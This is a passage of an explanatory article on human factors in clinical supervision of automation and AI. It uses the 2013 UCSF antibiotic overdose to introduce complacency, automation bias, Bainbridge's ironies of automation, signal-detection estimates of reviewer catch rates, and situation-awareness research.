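# Human factors and automation-induced error when clinicians supervise AI

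## What is automation-induced error?

Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when using tools, and the design of work to suit people. The field developed around aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, where machines gradually took over manual tasks and people were left to monitor them. Automation-induced error, one of the field's older subjects, is any error a person makes because of an automated system's advice, actions or silence. Examples include a pilot following a faulty instrument and a plant operator missing a leak because no alarm sounded.

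The problem appeared later in medicine. Hospital software now calculates doses, warns of drug interactions, marks suspicious areas on scans and drafts notes, and a clinician often has to review or approve the output before it takes effect. People in the field call this having a clinician in the loop. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, says that clinicians are shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI output. It warns that this arrangement assumes people review effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. One case from 2013, years before hospitals had language models, involved most of the errors the field has named.

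### The overdose at UCSF

The patient was a 16-year-old boy with NEMO deficiency syndrome, a rare genetic disease that causes repeated infections and bowel trouble. He had come to the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. That evening he took 38½ tablets of Septra, a common antibiotic, when he should have taken one. Robert Wachter, then chief of hospital medicine at UCSF, reconstructed the events in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015), and the other published accounts rely largely on his.

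The error began on the ordering screen. As Salber retells it in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, a pharmacist asked the resident, a doctor in training, to change her order so that the dose would total 160 mg. The original order was in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the hospital had set up its software to keep the unit from the previous entry. The resident typed 160, meaning the total dose, but the software recorded 160 mg per kilogram of the boy's weight.

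The strange number of tablets comes from the patient's weight. If one tablet held the intended 160 mg, then 38½ tablets held 6,160 mg, which is 160 mg/kg for a patient of about 38.5 kg. Treating a total dose as a per-kilogram dose multiplies it by the patient's weight in kilograms, so the same error would mean roughly a fourfold overdose in a newborn and a far larger one in an adult.

The resident went past the software's alerts. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on PSNet, AHRQ's patient-safety website. The advice was bad, but it had a basis in experience. The primer describes clinicians in one primary care study who received more than 100 alerts a day, and it concludes that the vast majority of alerts from ordering systems are clinically inconsequential. Busy people become desensitised to alerts ("alert fatigue") and then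 dismiss the important ones along with the trivial ones. In a single-institution study that PSNet summarises, clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 medication alerts in three years. They were right to override nearly all of the duplicate-drug and allergy alerts, but most of their overrides of alerts about kidney function or age were inappropriate.

A dispensing robot then processed the order instead of a pharmacist. Such robots pack what the order specifies, so there was no longer a step at which a person might have counted out 38 tablets and stopped to question the order.

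The last barrier was a nurse who had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a ward she did not know. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) gives her account and rounds the number of tablets up to 39. The dose looked large to her. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, but instead scanned the barcode on the first tablet, which confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and gave him the tablets. His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, so he did not object either. Hours later, after complaining of tingling and numbness, he had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered.

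The nurse doubted the order, but she took the match between the tablet and the order as evidence that the order was sound. A barcode scan only compares the item in the nurse's hand with the order on file, so it can catch the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but not an order that someone entered wrongly.

The robot had the same limitation, which matters when counting safety barriers. If an error had to get past an alert, a dispensing check, a barcode scan and a nurse's judgement, and each independently missed one error in ten, one error in 10,000 would reach the patient. But the robot and the scanner both checked against the order, so neither could stop an error in the order itself. Only the alert and the nurse could, so one such error in 100 would get through. The true rate was probably higher, because the scan also made the nurse less doubtful.

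Better software existed at the time, though it is less clear that it would have helped. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes ordering software for children that required the prescriber to type an out-of-range dose a second time before the order could go ahead. The developers chose this over a simple "OK" button because they wanted active participation. Retyping catches typing errors, but the resident at UCSF had entered the number she intended and only the unit was wrong, so she might well have typed 160 twice. A screen that displayed "6,160 mg, 38½ tablets" and required her to enter that total would have had a better chance of catching the error.

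The nurse noticed the dose and thought of asking about it, but she had no easy way to act on her doubt, and the scanner was closer to hand than a busy colleague. Her account fits poorly with Salber's conclusion that the staff relied on the computer more than on common sense, and that clinicians should speak up when something fails the "sniff test". Wachter told The World that people defer to technology "because we’ve gotten so used to it being righter than we are". On his account, this deference comes from long experience of machines being right, and a reminder to stay alert will not undo it.

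### Complacency, bias, omission and commission

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often or less closely than its failures warrant. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the other available evidence justifies. A biased supervisor may check carefully, see evidence that the machine is wrong, and still accept its output. The UCSF nurse showed automation bias when she trusted the scan over the heap of tablets in front of her.

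A clearer example of complacency comes from the same year. Bokser (2013), in *A Weighty Mistake*, discussed a 17-month-old girl whose weight a triage nurse had entered as 25 kilograms instead of 25 pounds. The ordering software multiplied the recommended dose per kilogram by that weight, divided the result into three daily doses and rounded it. The girl went home on 225 mg of the antibiotic clindamycin three times a day, when she needed 113 mg. Nobody in the emergency department noticed. Her mother, a medical student, saw the weight on the discharge papers after four doses, and the child was not seriously harmed. Bokser thought it likely that the clinicians had trusted the calculation and never reviewed the weight used in it. He also wondered whether a doctor who had to write out "25 kilograms, or 55 pounds" by hand would have realized that the toddler could not weigh that much. Bokser was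 medical director for IT at the children's hospital where the Septra overdose took place that year, so UCSF evidently knew about the hazard.

His "likely" matters because complacency is about where people look and how often, which incident reports seldom record. Researchers have therefore had to establish complacency in experiments, which have also examined why people become complacent with reliable machines in particular.

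Authors do not separate the two terms strictly. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes automation bias as accepting a system's guidance and ceasing to search for confirming evidence, which sounds much like complacency. Its table defines complacency as giving predictions more weight than they deserve, which is automation bias. When two studies seem to disagree about how common either one is, it helps to check what the experimenters measured before looking for a deeper explanation.

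The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied automated cockpits in the 1990s, divided the resulting errors into commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is acting on wrong machine output, as the UCSF nurse did. An omission error is failing to act because there was no prompt from the machine. A nurse makes an omission error by not calling a doctor to a deteriorating patient because the sepsis score on the screen has stayed low. In the toddler's case, the prescriber made a commission error by acting on a wrong dose. There was also an omission error, because the software gave no warning about a weight of 25 kg and no one questioned it, although the World Health Organization's growth charts put the 98th percentile for a girl of that age at 12.9 kg.

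Requiring clinicians to check the AI's output may reduce commission errors, but it does little about omission errors, because in those cases the screen shows nothing that would prompt a second look.

The resident and the nurse made opposite mistakes over the same order in the same hospital. The resident rejected correct output, which is under-reliance, while the nurse accepted incorrect output, which is over-reliance. Advice to trust the computer less would have been good for the nurse but harmful for the resident.

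### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley combined these opposite failures in a single scheme in *Humans and Automation* (1997), which became one of the standard papers of the field. "Use" is a person's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. "Disuse" is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and they said false alarms commonly cause it. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who remain. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse leads to both misuse and disuse.

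They explain false alarms by base rates. Suppose one order in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alert catches 95% of dangerous orders but also fires on 5% of safe ones. These figures are invented, but many real alerts perform worse. In 100,000 orders, the alert fires correctly 95 times and falsely almost 5,000 times, so about one alert in 54 is real. A doctor who dismisses every alert is right 98% of the time. She will rarely learn from experience that she dismissed a real one, while the alert's designers can truthfully report that it detects 95% of dangerous orders.

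In these terms, the UCSF nurse misused the scanner and the resident disused the alerts. Letting a dosing unit carry over silently from one entry to the next counts as abuse, even if no one intended harm or noticed they were making a decision. Incentives also encourage abuse, because each extra alert gives the vendor a little protection from liability while taking some of the clinician's attention. According to a 2016 commentary cited by PSNet, developers hesitate to remove useless alerts because they fear being held liable if a patient later comes to harm without one.

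These errors do not make automation a net harm. PSNet credits computerised ordering with a marked fall in prescribing errors, largely because it standardises doses and eliminates bad handwriting. Wachter himself said he would not go to a hospital without electronic records and barcodes. It is harder to say how much harm the new errors do. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory mentions 120 serious events related to health IT reported to the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, between January 2010 and June 2013. That count has no denominator, so it cannot show how often such events occur. A single overdose can show how safeguards fail together, but measuring error rates requires experiments and audits.

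### Supervisory control and Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers call the job that automation leaves to people supervisory control, a term that Thomas Sheridan of MIT did most to establish. A person sets goals and limits and intervenes from time to time, while a computer runs the process through its own sensors and controls. Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. A nurse managing several infusion pumps does all of this, but a doctor reading a risk score is a supervisor only in a loose sense, because the software controls nothing and she must take any action herself. Findings from cockpits and control rooms therefore apply more directly to clinical machines that act than to those that advise.

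The classic criticism of this division of labour is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. But the designers' own errors become a major source of trouble, and operators keep whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, and operators get little support for any of them.

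Two duties usually remain for the operator: monitoring the process and taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, so a formerly experienced operator may lose it after years of monitoring. It also requires a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one up, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Operators also usually have to take over when conditions are abnormal, and they then need more skill than average. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

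She thought monitoring was worse, although it looks easier. Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to force them to pay attention, but she remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

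Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. She called this "an impossible task". The operator cannot recompute the decisions in real time, so he can only judge whether they seem acceptable. And if the computer is there because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear whose judgement should win when the two differ.

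Several of the remedies Bainbridge proposed apply to clinical software with little change. She argued that failures of automatic systems should be obvious. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, it should use methods and a speed that people can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Many current AI systems do not meet that condition. Challen and colleagues describe the predictions of some neural networks as inscrutable and their errors as therefore hard to detect. Bainbridge also suggested that operators control the process manually for a short period each shift, or practise on simulators. The most successful systems may need the largest investment in operator training, because operators rarely have to intervene.

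The paper is an argument based on other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. It assumes a supervisor with little time and no better information than the machine has. Clinicians are often in a better position. A doctor who reviews a drafted note was present at the visit, and the UCSF nurse needed no calculation to see that 38 tablets were too many. That check was easy, but it still failed. A clinician may have no way to check a risk score that combines dozens of variables, and the two situations call for different help. Process plants have changed too, but when Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited the ironies in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, they still set out to find where these persist, across three domains that depend on critical technology.

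### Which part of the work the machine does

Calling a clinical task "automated" doesn't specify how much of it the machine does. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, splits any task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The paper uses a ten-step scale for decisions and actions. At the lowest step, the person does everything. At successive steps near the middle, the computer suggests one option, carries it out if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time. Near the top, it acts and informs the person afterwards, or only if it decides to. In the strict sense, a clinician is in the loop at the step where the computer waits for approval.

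The three were more cautious about automating decisions than about automating information. When a display is wrong, the person still has to make a decision and may notice the fault while making it, whereas someone who receives a finished decision has less opportunity to notice a fault. Common clinical tools divide roughly as follows.

| Tool | What the machine does | What the clinician still does |
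|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Analyses: compares an order or a reading with a rule | Judges whether the warning applies |
| Image readers | Analyse: mark or classify findings on a scan | Reads the image and weighs the mark |
| Risk scores | Gather and analyse: draw data from the record and estimate a probability | Decides whether and how to act |
| Language-model advisers | Analyse and propose a decision, such as a diagnosis or treatment | Judges the proposal and looks for what it leaves out |
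| Documentation tools | Gather and analyse: record a visit and draft the note | Compares the draft with the visit, corrects it and signs |
| Closed-loop devices, such as some insulin pumps | All four functions, within a narrow range | Sets limits, watches and takes over |
| Agents | All four functions, across several systems | Sets the goal, approves some steps and looks for errors |

The boundaries between these functions are less distinct than they look in a table. An image reader that puts urgent scans at the top of a worklist is classed as doing analysis, but it also determines which patient waits. A documentation tool can affect treatment when the next doctor prescribes from the note. The UCSF order passed through several functions, as software calculated the dose, an alert analysed it and a robot acted on it. The robot and the scanner made no treatment decisions, but both helped carry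 out a wrong one.

Agentic AI, the newest type in the table, pursues a goal through several steps and acts on other systems with limited human input. An AI adviser would suggest repeating an abnormal blood test, while an agent might order the test, message the patient, read the result and write the note.

Challen and colleagues judged in 2019 that autonomous systems were a long way from practical use in medicine. Progress outside medicine has since been quick. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Software practitioners have noticed that supervising agents resembles the work in Bainbridge's control rooms. The essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her paper to office work that agents do while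 a person monitors them and may step in. In a hospital, an agent that linked ordering to dispensing and messaging would also remove some of the handovers at which a person now sees the order. The nurse at UCSF had her doubt at such a handover.

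## Why does a reliable machine make its supervisor less watchful?

Twenty years before the Septra overdose, psychologists tested in a laboratory whether people stop checking a machine that usually works. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people run a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while software monitored a set of gauges for them.

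*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the version with several tasks, which 24 adults completed. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges moved off centre. The software usually detected the fault, lit a red warning light and corrected it within four seconds. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to spot the pointer and press a key. If the participant didn't respond within ten seconds, the program reset the gauge.

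One group used software whose reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of every 16 faults (87.5%) for half of the group and 9 of every 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For the second group, reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The software caught about 72% of faults on average in both groups, so the groups differed only in whether its reliability varied.

The groups began with similar detection rates, but a substantial gap had opened by about 20 minutes, according to the 1993 paper. After the fourth ten-minute block, people with variable software were catching more than 80% of the faults the software missed, while detection among people with constant software stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters shut the automation down completely. The constant group then improved but never caught up.

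The researchers had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's proposal that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and that routine and repetition then fix that view. A machine that behaves the same way in every block gives its user no reason to revise that first view.

Within the constant group, the software's accuracy made no detectable difference. People whose software missed seven of 16 faults were no better at catching them than people whose software missed two. With 24 participants, each of these subgroups probably had about six people, so the experiment could easily have overlooked a moderate effect. Still, people stopped watching even software that failed nearly half the time, which can hardly have earned much confidence. In this experiment, "reliable" therefore has to mean predictable as well as accurate.

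The procedure resembles clinical work in two ways. First, the experimenters told all participants to concentrate on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, but also to catch whatever the automation missed. Hospitals do something similar when they buy software to save clinicians time and then ask them to check all of its output. Second, when a participant missed a fault, the pointer still returned to the centre after ten seconds and the light stayed green, so someone who missed most of the faults had little way of finding out.

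### Where the attention goes

When people had only the gauges to watch, they detected faults very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the software's reliability was constant or variable. This result is hard to reconcile with the everyday idea of complacency as a smug or lazy attitude, because such an attitude should appear with one task as well as with three.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, instead explained the drop in watchfulness mainly by how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks must divide limited attention among them. Manual tasks go visibly wrong soon after she neglects them, whereas the automated task usually carries on without her. Each time she looks away from the machine and nothing bad happens, she has a little more reason to look away again. Eventually it fails while she is busy with something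 else. When monitoring the machine is her only task, nothing competes for her attention, so she keeps watching it.

Some psychologists call this gradual process "learned carelessness". Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to clinicians in *Automation complacency* and added that time pressure and workload make it worse. Very few clinicians supervise software in conditions like those of the single-task experiment. A doctor who checks a drafted discharge letter usually has other patients waiting and a phone that may ring.

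Moving attention away from an automated task also has benefits, which is partly why people form the habit. In a companion experiment, Parasuraman, Bahri and their co-workers automated one of three tasks at a time. People steered better when software handled the gauges or the fuel, although these gains shrank with practice. They supervised the automated task only moderately well. When asked afterwards about small irregularities in the automation, they reported 50% of those in the steering, 40% in the gauge monitoring and 25% in the fuel management, the most complicated task. This was a rough measure, because it relied on memory and each group had six people.

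Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. This fits their account, since someone who practises with a machine that nearly always works also gets used to looking elsewhere. Expertise helps her interpret a gauge once she examines it, but has less influence on how often she examines it. Experience may still offer some protection in particular tasks. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found that more experienced pathology experts depended less on an AI's estimates, though time pressure increased dependence.

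Attention can also fail when a person is looking in the right place. Parasuraman and Manzey discussed people who looked at information that contradicted the machine and followed the machine anyway. Such a person opens the right display and looks at the right number without taking in what it means. Bainbridge's log-keeping operators had the same problem. For this reason, Parasuraman and Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same attentional process.

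Hospitals that audit clinicians' checks can use electronic records to confirm that a doctor opened a blood result before approving an AI's recommendation, but not that she compared the two. A rule requiring clinicians to open every source document would get those who never looked to do so, but it might not help those who look without taking anything in.

### Long watches and rare errors

Even without competing tasks, people get worse at watching for rare events as time passes. Norman Mackworth demonstrated this in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. Their detection fell noticeably within the first half hour, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Many researchers now think it happens because constant watching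 uses up attention faster than people can restore it, rather than because people get bored. People often describe monitoring as hard work, which fits this view.

A clinician who approves drafts one after another has more to do than Mackworth's volunteers, because every draft needs a decision, and may be more like someone searching images for a target. Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers missed a target object several times as often when it appeared in 1% of images as when it appeared in 50%. This low-prevalence effect depends on how rare the targets are, whereas the vigilance decrement depends on how long the person has been searching. Later experiments suggested that people who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one.

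Someone reviewing an AI's output is looking for its errors, and each improvement in the AI makes those errors rarer. Wolfe's volunteers did worst when their targets were rare, so reviewers are likely to miss a larger share of errors as the AI improves. Some of these misses are mistakes, but even a perfectly rational reviewer would make others.

### How many errors would an ideal reviewer catch?

Signal detection theory can estimate how many. Engineers devised it for radar, and psychologists adopted it because it separates a person's ability to distinguish two things from the amount of evidence the person wants before acting.

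Suppose x measures how suspicious each AI output looks to a reviewer. Among correct outputs, x follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Among wrong outputs, it follows the same curve centred on 2. The distance between the centres is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ (pronounced "d prime"), so here d′ = 2. She flags every output that scores above a threshold, c. With c halfway between the centres, she would catch 84% of the errors and wrongly flag 16% of the correct outputs.

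Halfway is rarely the best place for it. Call the share of wrong outputs p. A reviewer who wants to keep her total costs as low as possible should flag an output when its score is at least β times as probable for a wrong output as for a correct one, where

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

For two bell curves of equal width, that ratio of probabilities at a score x is e raised to the power d′x − d′²/2. Setting it equal to β and solving for x gives the best threshold:

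c = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′.

If 10% of outputs are wrong and a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, β is 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the threshold is 1 + ln(9)/2, or about 2.10. An ideal reviewer catches the 46% of wrong outputs that score above this threshold. If only 1% of outputs are wrong, β rises to 99 and the threshold to 3.30, and she catches about 10% of the errors. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm at that same 1% error rate, β drops to 99/50 = 1.98 and the threshold to 1.34, and she catches about 74.5%.

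The next table gives the results for 10,000 outputs, together with two further cases.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 2.10 | 461 | 539 | 161 |
| 1% | 1 | 3.30 | 10 | 90 | 5 |
| 10% | 50 | 0.14 | 968 | 32 | 3,990 |
| 1% | 50 | 1.34 | 74 | 26 | 890 |
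| 0.1% | 50 | 2.50 | 3 | 7 | 62 |

The reviewer is equally perceptive in every row. When mistakes are equally serious, her catch rate falls from 46% to 10% purely because errors have become rarer. Fewer errors get past her, 90 instead of 539, but a hospital that saw the lower catch rate in an audit might suspect its staff of slacking.

Missed errors matter more than false alarms in medicine, but their number falls surprisingly little, from 32 to 26, when the AI's error rate drops tenfold from 10% to 1%. Nearly all the benefit is time saved for the reviewer, who wrongly flags 890 outputs instead of 3,990. Another tenfold improvement in the AI cuts the misses to seven, but the reviewer then catches only three of the ten errors, and most of the remaining safety comes from the AI's own accuracy.

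These figures are for an ideal reviewer who knows the error rate. A real reviewer has to estimate it from experience, and she seldom learns about the errors she misses. If 1% of outputs are wrong but she believes the figure is 0.1%, she will use the threshold in the last row and catch 31% of the errors instead of 74.5%. The people in the flight simulation who missed most of the faults could have underestimated the fault rate in the same way, because the program reset the gauges without telling them.

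The calculation also keeps d′ at 2, which may be too high. As an AI improves, its obvious mistakes might disappear before its plausible ones, leaving errors that are harder to spot. If d′ fell to 1 while the error rate was 1% and a miss still counted as much as 50 false alarms, an ideal supervisor would catch about 43% of errors.

The ratio of 50 is arbitrary, and in practice the workplace affects it. At that ratio and a 1% error rate, an ideal reviewer wrongly flags about 12 correct outputs for every error she catches. A manager who sees the delays from flagging but not the harm from missed errors may press her to flag fewer outputs, which means treating a miss as less harmful than it is. Whether a given check is worth doing depends on the same ratio.

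### Is complacency a real thing?

If even an ideal reviewer misses most errors under some conditions, a missed error doesn't prove that anyone was complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection in 2000. A supervisor with several things to watch has to check them in turn, and even the best schedule leaves gaps in which a failure can go unseen. In their view, researchers may call her complacent only if they can show that she checked less often than the best schedule required.

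*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addressed that challenge for a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and found the schedule with the lowest penalty, which was the same whatever the automation's reliability. This doesn't contradict the signal-detection example, which concerns how much evidence to demand after looking, not how often to look. Applied to existing data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. The result gives some support to both sides, because these people did monitor badly but complacency does not seem to be a good explanation.

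Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, questioned the concept of complacency itself. It was their main example of a "folk model", an everyday notion that passes for a scientific one. They argued that such a model replaces one label with another without breaking the problem into things researchers can measure. It is also hard to falsify. An investigator may say that a pilot missed a warning because he was complacent, and then cite the missed warning as evidence of complacency. People also easily apply the label to situations it was never meant for. Dekker and Hollnagel recommended studying what people do and relying less on guesses about their states of mind.

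Dekker later added a moral complaint in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015). He wrote that investigators see a bad outcome, pick out the few facts that would have prevented it, and then blame the person's motivation for missing them. Complacency was one of his examples. The operator had to choose among all the gauges without knowing, as the investigator does, which one mattered. If the boy at UCSF had not been harmed, probably no one would have examined the nurse's state of mind.

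Defenders of the concept can point to the design of the original experiment. Parasuraman and his co-workers predicted beforehand that the constant group would fall behind, a prediction that could have failed, so they were not applying the label in hindsight to an unlucky individual. Both groups had the same instructions and similar skill at the start, and the average reliability was the same. Defenders can also point to a possible mechanism that does not involve attitudes. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation, built from simple connected units that learn, which reproduced the basic loss of detection, the effect of variable reliability, and the benefit of handing control back to the operator from time to time.

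The experiment also gives some evidence against the claim that sparse checking is rational. The two groups steered and managed fuel about equally well, but the variable group caught far more faults. If people with constant software had been sensibly saving their attention for other work, they should have done that work better. This suggests that they could have checked more with little harm to their other tasks. However, the sample was small, and extra checking may have taken effort that the scores did not record. The participants were also not told how heavily to weigh a missed fault, so there was no agreed standard for how much checking was enough.

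Both sides have a point, but they often use the word "complacency" differently. Experiments provide decent evidence of complacency as a repeatable change in how groups of people monitor steady automation. There is usually no such support for calling one clinician complacent after an accident. To justify that judgment, an investigator would need to know how often the machine failed, what else the clinician had to do at the time, and how often she had been checking the machine before the day of the accident. Hospitals seldom have a record of how often a clinician checked.

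## What does a clinician lose track of when a machine does the work?

Counting a clinician's checks doesn't measure what she knew afterwards. Human factors researchers call that knowledge situation awareness. It has three levels: perceiving what is happening (perception), understanding it (comprehension), and foreseeing what comes next (projection). The engineer Mica Endsley defined it this way in 1988, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still uses her definition.

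For example, a nurse is caring for a 70-year-old man two days after bowel surgery. At the level of perception, she notices that he is breathing 24 times a minute, his pulse is 104 and his systolic blood pressure is 105. At the level of comprehension, she connects these numbers with his swollen abdomen and his usual systolic pressure of 150, and suspects that the join in his bowel is leaking. At the level of projection, she expects him to be in shock by evening if nobody treats him, so she calls the surgeon now.

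Software can collect all the numbers without doing most of this work. NEWS2, the early warning score that British hospitals use, gives the man two points for his breathing, one for his pulse and one for his blood pressure. If his temperature, oxygen level and alertness are normal, he scores 4, one point short of the total that triggers an urgent review. The score uses only his current pressure, so he gets the same point as a man whose pressure is always 105. A nurse who took the readings herself might remember yesterday's, but if the monitor sends the readings straight to the record, she may know little more than his score.

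In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) identified attention and working memory (the small amount a person can hold in mind at once) as critical limits on awareness. A nurse with eight patients can't keep every reading in her head, which is a good reason to have software collect them.

### Freezing the simulation

Asking people how aware they feel is a weak test, because someone who has missed a fact doesn't know she missed it. In Endsley's alternative, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), an experimenter stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions about that moment. For the surgical patient, the questions might be "What is his breathing rate?", "What is the most likely cause?" and "What will his blood pressure do in the next half hour?" The experimenter then compares the answers with the true state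 of the simulation.

Simon Cooper and his colleagues in Australia used the method in 2010 with nursing students managing simulated deteriorating patients. The US Army's aeromedical research laboratory (USAARL) was still using it in a 2026 report on 24 aviators working with adaptive automation, alongside the aviators' own ratings and measures of where they looked.

SAGAT blanks the screens, which makes it partly a test of memory. An experienced nurse may not memorise a breathing rate that she can read off the monitor at any time, and she would score lower for this sensible habit. A rival method leaves the displays on and times the answers. Questions about causes and consequences also need an agreed right answer, which is easier to write for a simulated patient than to find for a real one. Most of the evidence comes from simulators because work on a real ward can't be paused for questions.

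### Out of the loop

The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of detecting a failure and taking over after a machine has been doing the work. Endsley and Kiris tested it in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system, an early kind of AI built from rules, gave people varying amounts of help. Then the system failed and they had to decide for themselves. People who had received more help were less aware of the situation and took longer to decide after the failure.

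People under full automation knew the basic facts about as well as those who worked manually, but they understood less of what the facts meant for the task. They had evidently kept looking at the information, so complacency can't be the whole explanation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people passively received the result instead of working it out themselves.

They also listed changes in feedback and the slower loss of skill. An anaesthetist who squeezes a breathing bag by hand can feel roughly how stiff the patient's lungs are. A ventilator delivers breaths more evenly and for longer, but she has to get that information from a number or a curve on a screen.

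Individual experiments disagreed about how much automation was too much. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Many of the original papers did not report effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated a rank correlation. It ranges from +1, when every step up in automation went with a better result, to −1, when every step up went with a worse one. The table gives the averages. For workload, a negative value means people found the work lighter.

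| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore helped when it worked normally and hurt when it failed. The researchers called this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. But only five of the nine experiments on failures found worse performance with more automation, and the results for awareness were similarly mixed.

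The effect was much stronger in experiments comparing automation that only supplies or analyses information with automation that also selects an action. In clinical terms, that is the difference between a risk score and software that proposes a treatment. In these experiments, the correlation with performance was +0.68 in ordinary operation and −0.90 after the automation broke down. Onnasch and her co-workers suggested that people keep the situation in mind by choosing actions themselves.

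This is one of the field's most useful findings for designers, but little evidence supports it. Six experiments crossed the boundary, but only two of them measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin group that led the meta-analysis. The participants in most of the 18 experiments were students. "Breakdown" meant that the automation stopped completely, which people can usually see, whereas a clinical AI system is more likely to keep running and give a wrong answer.

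Endsley herself had earlier reported a conflicting result. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), she and David Kaber had 30 people perform a control task and found that awareness was higher when the computer chose among the options, possibly because not having to choose left people more attention for the situation. Participants recovered worst from failures when the computer had also been carrying out the actions.

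Despite these conflicts, a National Academies committee reached a practical conclusion close to Onnasch's. It judged AI to be most useful, and least likely to leave people out of the loop, when it helps them understand events, especially by combining large and varied sets of data.

### Does the effect survive outside the laboratory?

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with professional operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The operators worked through procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation coped no worse and scored better on the study's measure of awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

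Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant failed while the software supporting the crew kept working. They also objected that the awareness measure captured whether operators knew which readings mattered, but not whether they knew their current values. With eight crews in each condition, the study might also have missed a real effect.

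The objection about the valve is strong, and it separates two questions that hospitals often confuse: whether working software helps staff when a patient gets worse, and what happens when the software is wrong. If the plant corresponds to the patient and the procedure software to a clinical tool, the simulator study is modest evidence that working software can help, but it provides very little evidence on the second question.

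The reply by Wickens and colleagues is less convincing where it gives weight to operators' own reports of feeling further out of the loop with more automation. A 2020 meta-analysis by Endsley found that people's ratings of their awareness diverge from their scores on objective tests. Hospital wards are complex settings, and Wickens and colleagues conceded that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings and that the evidence for such settings "remains ambiguous".

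### The automation conundrum

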